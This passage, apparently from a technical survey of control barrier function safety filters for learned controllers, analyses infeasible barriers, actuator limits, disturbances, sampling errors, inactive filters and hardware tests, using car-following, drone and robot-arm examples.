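- The input affects the margin wherever the filter has to act.
- The sensors and the solver are accurate enough.

Kim (2026) writes in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* that many papers assume the first condition instead of checking it. A theorem that assumes a safe controller exists and concludes that the system is safe is correct but uninformative. Kim therefore calls h a candidate CBF until someone has verified it under the true input limits.

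### A barrier that the brakes cannot enforce

The barrier in the car-following problem, h = d − 1.8v, is only a candidate, but Yang and colleagues assume it is valid. The following check is not in their paper and uses only their equations.

At 30 m/s with a gap of 54 metres, the car is exactly on the boundary, so h = 0 and α(h) = 0 for every class-K function α. The CBF condition becomes

16 − 0.82·30 − 4.5u ≥ 0, or u ≤ −1.91.

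On the boundary, full braking (u = −1) gives ḣ = 20.5 − 0.82v, where v is the speed in m/s. This is negative at every speed above 25 m/s, so no admissible input satisfies the condition there. At 30 m/s, for example, the margin shrinks at 4.1 metres per second even under full braking.

Even under full braking from this state, the car breaks the 1.8-second rule for two seconds. The margin falls to about −1.9 metres after one second and returns to zero a second later. The car comes no closer than about 34 metres to the car in front, but no controller can make the safe set forward invariant, so the theorem doesn't apply to this set.

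With α(h) = h, the CBF-QP has a solution when h ≥ 0.82v − 20.5. At 30 m/s this requires a gap of at least 58.1 metres. On the edge of this region, full braking is the only safe input, and it keeps the car inside the region at speeds up to about 30.5 m/s. The CBF-QP therefore always has a solution in a run that starts at 30 m/s with a gap of 60 or 100 metres. Kim recommends this kind of repair, in which the designer claims safety only for a smaller set of states.

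### Why changing α is not enough

Either a shallow or a steep α can leave the filter without a solution. Zeng and colleagues found this for a shallow α. Kim warns that a steep α lets the machine approach the boundary so fast that the actuators may not be able to stop it in time.

Suppose the car starts at 30 m/s with a gap of 60 metres and the network always proposes full throttle. The filter always finds a solution with α(h) = h, but with α(h) = 10h it first intervenes when 1.3 metres of margin are left, and about 0.1 seconds later it would need more braking than the car can provide.

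*On the Degree of Safety* (2026) simulates a similar case with a high-order CBF. Doubling the gain when the program first becomes infeasible restores feasibility only temporarily, and at some states even maximum braking is not enough. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) shows that the slope of a linear α can make no difference for quadratic barriers around an obstacle in a linear system. If the inputs are unlimited and some constant input can hold the system at the obstacle's centre, then either every positive slope works throughout the safe set or none does.

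### Repairing the barrier

A better fix is to include the braking distance in h. For a point mass approaching a wall at speed v with maximum deceleration u_max, Kim gives the condition p ≥ v²/(2u_max), where p is the distance to the wall. The same idea yields two valid barriers for the car, one that prevents only collisions and one that enforces the 1.8-second rule.

| Purpose | Barrier | Gap required at 30 m/s |
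|---|---|---|
| 1.8-second rule, as published | d − 1.8v | 54.0 m, but not enforceable |
| 1.8-second rule, corrected | d − 1.8v − 0.082(v − 25)² above 25 m/s | 56.1 m |
| No collision | d − (v − 16)²/8.2 above 16 m/s | 23.9 m |

The correction to the 1.8-second rule adds only two metres to the required gap at 30 m/s. It works because full braking slows the car by at least 5 m/s² at speeds above 25 m/s. The extra term then shrinks at least as fast as d − 1.8v does, so ḣ ≥ 0. Zeng and colleagues note that Ames and colleagues had already designed a valid cruise-control barrier in 2016 by integrating the car's motion under its input limits.

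This calculation can rarely be done by hand for more complicated systems. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Belta and Cassandras, 2020) adds another constraint, enforced by its own CBF, which guarantees that the quadratic program stays feasible. The backup set method starts from a small set in which a simple backup controller can keep the system safe. The filter permits only inputs after which the backup controller could still bring the system safely into this set. The backup controller's own input always meets this condition, so the program has a solution under the actuator limits even when h is not a CBF. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) proves this for suitable choices of α, and *Braking within Barriers* (2025) applies the method to vehicles with limited braking.

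Many designers instead add a slack variable s ≥ 0 and penalise its size:

minimise (u − û)² + ρs², subject to L_f h + L_g h·u + α(h) + s ≥ 0.

This program always has a solution, so training does not fail at the first infeasible state. But the designer loses the safety guarantee, as *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out. At 30 m/s and a gap of 54 metres, the slack is at least 4.1, the rate at which the margin shrinks under full braking.

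A quadratic penalty on the slack s also loosens the safety constraint in states where the filter could satisfy it exactly. At a gap of 60 metres with û = 0.5, α(h) = h and ρ = 1, the program uses a slack of 0.23 although a solution with zero slack exists. A larger ρ reduces this unnecessary slack, and a sufficiently heavy penalty on s instead of s² removes it.

A designer can check with little computation whether the CBF condition can be met at a single state. Zeng and colleagues show that a solution exists exactly when at least one corner of the set of admissible inputs satisfies the condition. If each actuator has its own limits, the best corner sets each actuator to the limit that raises h faster. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) uses this structure to check feasibility and to compute the closest safe input in a finite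 number of steps. Testing many states does not prove that a solution exists at the states between them. For systems with few state variables, Kim points to reachability analysis, which can compute the largest safe set.

Kim also objects to testing barriers on systems that are safe anyway. A robot with ẋ = u stops as soon as the input is zero, so it can always avoid a fixed obstacle. Many of the planar experiments use this model, but success on it doesn't show that the same barrier would work on a machine with inertia.

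### Errors in the model

If the real system obeys ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x), but the layer's model omits the disturbance d(x), then the margin h(x) has a true rate of change that differs from the calculated rate by ∇h·d.

For the car, a 5% downhill slope adds about 0.5 m/s² of acceleration, which lowers ḣ by 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 metres per second. While the filter is active with α(h) = h, the true rate is ḣ = −h − 0.9, so the margin h approaches −0.9 metres. The car ends up nearly a metre too close, even though every applied input satisfied the CBF condition that the layer computed.

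A robust CBF, like the one in Emam and colleagues' filter, makes the condition hold for the worst expected disturbance. The simplest version subtracts an upper bound δ on the size of ∇h·d from the left-hand side. With δ = 0.9, the car is safe on the slope but stays 0.9 metres farther back than necessary on a level road. The brakes must also overcome the disturbance at the boundary, so the original barrier works there only up to 23.9 m/s, down from 25 m/s.

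Designers can reduce this caution by having the controller learn the disturbance during operation. In a cruise-control simulation with unknown resistance, *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) found that a robust CBF braked far earlier than necessary. An adaptive version learned the resistance and followed the lead car more closely without violating the constraint.

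### Neural Barriers

Adaptive CBFs usually assume that the error has a known form with a few unknown constants. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and trains a small neural network on recent flight data to predict d(x). Conformal prediction compares the network's predictions with fresh data to estimate how large the remaining error could be. The filter enforces a high-order CBF for the worst error within that bound. The filter runs 100 times a second, while the error bound updates 10 times a second and the network twice a second.

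In simulation, a robot was given a circular path to follow inside a round obstacle, so the filter had to keep it outside the obstacle. The disturbance alternately pushed the robot towards the obstacle and away from it. Over ten trials, a robust CBF kept the robot 1.59 metres from the obstacle on average, with no violations. A tuned adaptive CBF kept it 0.28 metres away but violated the safety constraint 42.5% of the time. Neural Barriers kept it 0.36 metres away while learning online and 0.16 metres away after pre-training, both without violations.

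These two results used an error bound computed from finite differences, so the bound's validity depends on how well those differences approximate the true disturbance. Pan and colleagues also prove a bound that avoids this approximation but assumes known limits on how fast the dynamics, the network's prediction and the trajectory can change. With that bound, the online controller stayed 2.62 metres away, farther than the robust CBF did. The probability in the guarantee applies to one prediction at a time, so a bound that holds with 90% probability at each moment doesn't give a 90% chance of safety over a flight of thousands of moments.

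A 38-gram Crazyflie then flew a figure of eight in a 7.6 m/s wind, using the finite-difference bound at 90% confidence. The drone had to stay at least one metre from the centres of two obstacles. The table gives averages over five flights.

| Controller | Time in violation | Average distance from the boundary (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust CBF | 0.06% | 0.27 |
| Adaptive CBF, constant error | 53.01% | 0.06 |
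| Neural Barriers, online, late start | 0.38% | 0.16 |
| Neural Barriers, online, early start | 1.43% | 0.18 |
| Neural Barriers, one round of pre-training | 0.41% | 0.14 |
| Neural Barriers, two rounds of pre-training | 1.38% | 0.12 |

Neural Barriers let the drone fly much closer than the robust CBF did and was far safer than the adaptive CBF, but every version violated the constraint at times. The early-start version began learning after about 4 seconds of data instead of 20, which suggests that too little data caused many of its violations.

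### Control at intervals

A digital controller keeps each input constant for a time Δt, so the CBF condition holds at the start of each interval but may fail during it.

*CBF-RL* bounds the resulting error for a system with q̇ = v, simulated in steps q_{k+1} = q_k + Δt·v_k, and a linear class-K function αh. After one step, the margin equals h(q_k) + Δt·∇h·v_k plus a remainder, which arises because h is generally curved. The CBF condition makes the first two terms at least (1 − αΔt)h(q_k). If μ(Δt) is the largest possible size of the remainder, repeating the step k times gives

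h(q_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k·h(q₀) − μ(Δt)/(αΔt).

The first term decays towards zero, so in the long run the bound permits a violation of up to μ(Δt)/(αΔt). This amount shrinks to zero as the time step does.

For example, suppose the planar robot, which must stay within 5 metres of the origin (h = 25 − ‖x‖²), has a top speed of 3 m/s, with α = 1 and Δt = 0.02 seconds. The remainder is at most (0.02 × 3)² = 0.0036, so h may fall to −0.18, which puts the robot 1.8 cm outside the circle. With the 0.005-second steps that the Caltech team used for its humanoid, the robot may be about 0.5 cm outside.

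The bound applies only at the sample times, so it doesn't limit how far the system strays between them. It also requires the system to stay within some bounded region, and it doesn't cover machines with inertia.

Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, cover the whole interval for general control-affine systems. They bound how far the state can move in one step and make the filter enforce h ≥ d instead of h ≥ 0. For a linear α with slope γ, the required tightening is

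d ≥ L_π·M·e(Δt)/γ.

Here e(Δt) is the farthest the state can move in one step, M is the largest value of ‖L_g h‖, and L_π measures how sharply the controller's output changes with the state. A neural network with a large L_π therefore needs a larger tightening or a faster computer, and ordinary training doesn't limit L_π.

In a simulation at 10,000 updates per second, the required tightenings were only 0.0002 and 0.0007. At 100 updates per second, the quadratic program had no solution with the tightened sets. The filter behaved about as well at that rate without tightening, but the guarantee no longer applied.

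### Filters that switch off near the boundary

Where L_g h = 0, the input does not affect ḣ, so if the barrier condition holds, the filter passes any input within the actuator limits. The same happens where L_g h is small and no input within those limits is large enough to violate the condition.

Brunke and colleagues use the barrier h = 1 − p² − 2v² for a cart with position p, velocity v and acceleration u, which gives L_g h = −4v. When the cart is at rest on the boundary at p = −1, both L_g h and L_f h are zero, so any acceleration satisfies the barrier condition, including one that pushes the cart out of the safe set. If the controller holds u = −1 for 0.1 seconds, h falls to about −0.03. The cart is then moving, so L_g h is no longer zero and the filter pushes the cart back. This cycle can repeat as chattering.

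States where L_g h = 0 are common. Brunke and colleagues state that if the safe set is bounded and the input matrix is constant, every level surface of h inside the set contains at least one. The result requires fewer independent inputs than states, which is the case for most machines with inertia. The state space then has a direction in which no input pushes directly. At the point of the surface farthest along it, the gradient of h is parallel to that direction, so L_g h = 0. The robot with ẋ = u has no such point on its boundary, and neither does the car, whose safe set is unbounded and whose L_g h is always −4.5.

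To prevent chattering and safety violations, Brunke and colleagues use several barriers, chosen so that L_g h is never close to zero for all of them at once. In the cart simulation, a controller that always output −1 stood in for the network. With one barrier, the cart chattered and left the safe set, but with two overlapping ellipses it did neither. Tests on a real quadrotor with 60 filter updates a second showed the same difference. The designer still has to find barriers whose conditions can all be met by a single admissible input. Brunke and colleagues search for them by random sampling, which in general does not prove that such an input exists at every state.

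### Sensing and solver errors

The layer computes h from measurements. If the measured gap is 1 metre too large and the measured speed is 0.5 m/s too low, the computed h is 1.9 metres too large. With α(h) = h, the highest permitted input is too large by 0.51, about half of full braking. A steeper α makes this worse because it multiplies the error in h. Measurement errors like these caused most of the crashes in BarrierNet's simulated driving tests.

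Solver errors are usually smaller. The splitting method of Li and colleagues stopped with the car's input 0.003 above the bound. With α(h) = h, an error of this size at every step would lower the margin by only about 1.4 cm.

A barrier that is a neural network adds errors in its derivatives. Kamaldar (2026) points out in *Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation* that if a program approximates the Lie derivatives L_f h and L_g h by finite differences, the filter enforces a different constraint from the one the designer analysed. Kamaldar presents a compiler that generates code to compute these derivatives exactly, apart from rounding, and tests the code on a small microcontroller. The compiler doesn't check whether the trained network is a valid barrier.

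### Does training through the layer make errors matter more?

A controller trained through the layer may depend more on the guarantee. The training objective often favours states close to the boundary, such as a short gap to the car in front, and the controller isn't penalised for pushing against the simulated layer. Yang and colleagues note that the projection also tends to put inputs on the edge of the set of safe inputs. At that edge, the margin often shrinks as fast as the CBF condition permits. A car would absorb the effect of the 5% slope if it had two metres to spare, but not if it had used up its margin.

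Some experiments support this concern. BarrierNet passed closer to obstacles than a layer with fixed parameters did, and it crashed far more often under heavy image noise. In Pan and colleagues' drone flights, the second round of pre-training brought the drone closer to the boundary and more than tripled the time it spent in violation. Neither result isolates the effect of training a controller through the layer, because BarrierNet also learned its α, and Pan and colleagues trained only the disturbance model.

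Other evidence suggests the opposite. An added filter also holds the system at the boundary if the network keeps pushing toward it, as in the full-throttle car example. Training through the layer can teach a network to stay away from the boundary, as it did for Zhao and colleagues' robot, which learned to avoid the gap where the added filter got stuck. In *CBF-RL*, random velocity errors of about 20% of top speed did not lower the success rate of the robot trained with both the filter and the reward term, as long as the filter was on. However, that robot had trained with such errors.

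A direct test would run a built-in layer and an added filter with the same model error and compare how often the system leaves the safe set under each. Until someone runs that test, a designer who trains through the layer should include disturbances in the rollouts and use a robust condition, so that the system still has some real margin when it runs along the computed boundary.

### When no barrier is known

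A barrier is hard to write down for a robot arm that must not knock over a cereal box. The designer can say which box angles count as failure, but not which combinations of angle and speed make a fall inevitable.

In *Sim2CBF*, Knoedler, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtain the barrier from a simulator. They choose a backup policy, such as retracting the arm, and simulate it from the current state. The barrier value is the smallest margin to failure along the simulated path. A state counts as safe if the backup policy avoids failure from there.

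The simulator may not provide derivatives, so the filter uses a different calculation from the usual CBF-QP:

1. Choose a few candidate inputs, including the proposed input and the backup policy's input.
2. Simulate one step with each candidate, followed by the backup policy, and record how the barrier value changes.
3. Solve a quadratic program for the weighted average of the candidates that is closest to the proposed input and satisfies an interpolated CBF condition.
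4. Blend the result with the backup input, giving the backup input more weight as the margin shrinks and full weight at zero.

The last step is needed because the interpolated condition is only approximate. The guarantee is that an undisturbed system's predicted path avoids failure at the sampled times within the simulated horizon. It doesn't cover the time between samples, and the box could still fall after the horizon ends.

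In simulation, a seven-joint arm pushed a box whose mass was known only to lie between 1.3 and 1.7 kg. Although the filter simulated both extreme masses, it prevented failure in only 92% of 50 trials. On a real arm, the filter took 45 milliseconds per step on average and 66 at most. Knoedler and colleagues plot two trials but give no success rate. The filter intervened earlier than necessary because they allowed for errors in the measured position of the box.

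An alternative is to train a neural network as the barrier. Knoedler and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated car that used a learned model of its camera images. They trained the neural barrier with two obstacles, then removed one and retrained only the image model and the failure detector. The table shows how often the car got past safely.

| Filter | Two obstacles | One obstacle |
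|---|---|---|
| Sim2CBF | 95% | 94% |
| Neural CBF | 100% | 11% |

The neural barrier was better in the environment it was trained for, but it needed retraining after the change. A long training run with Sim2CBF as a built-in layer would take a great deal of computation, because each filter step needs 500 simulated paths with the settings used on the real arm (50 disturbance samples and nine candidates). Without derivatives of the simulator, the designer would also have to train by reinforcement learning instead of differentiating whole rollouts.

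### Tests on hardware

Researchers have tested most of these conditions on real hardware, but only on a few machines. Brunke and colleagues' quadrotor experiments showed that an inactive filter causes real violations and that a second barrier can prevent them. A learned correction worked on the Crazyflie flying in wind, with occasional violations. The Unitree G1 in *CBF-RL* walked without a filter, so its trials don't test the layer's guarantee.

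Kim notes that demonstrations typically include 10 to 100 trials and that even a million successes would not prove forward invariance. Small samples also leave the failure rate uncertain. After five independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence, and after 100 such trials it could be as high as 3%.
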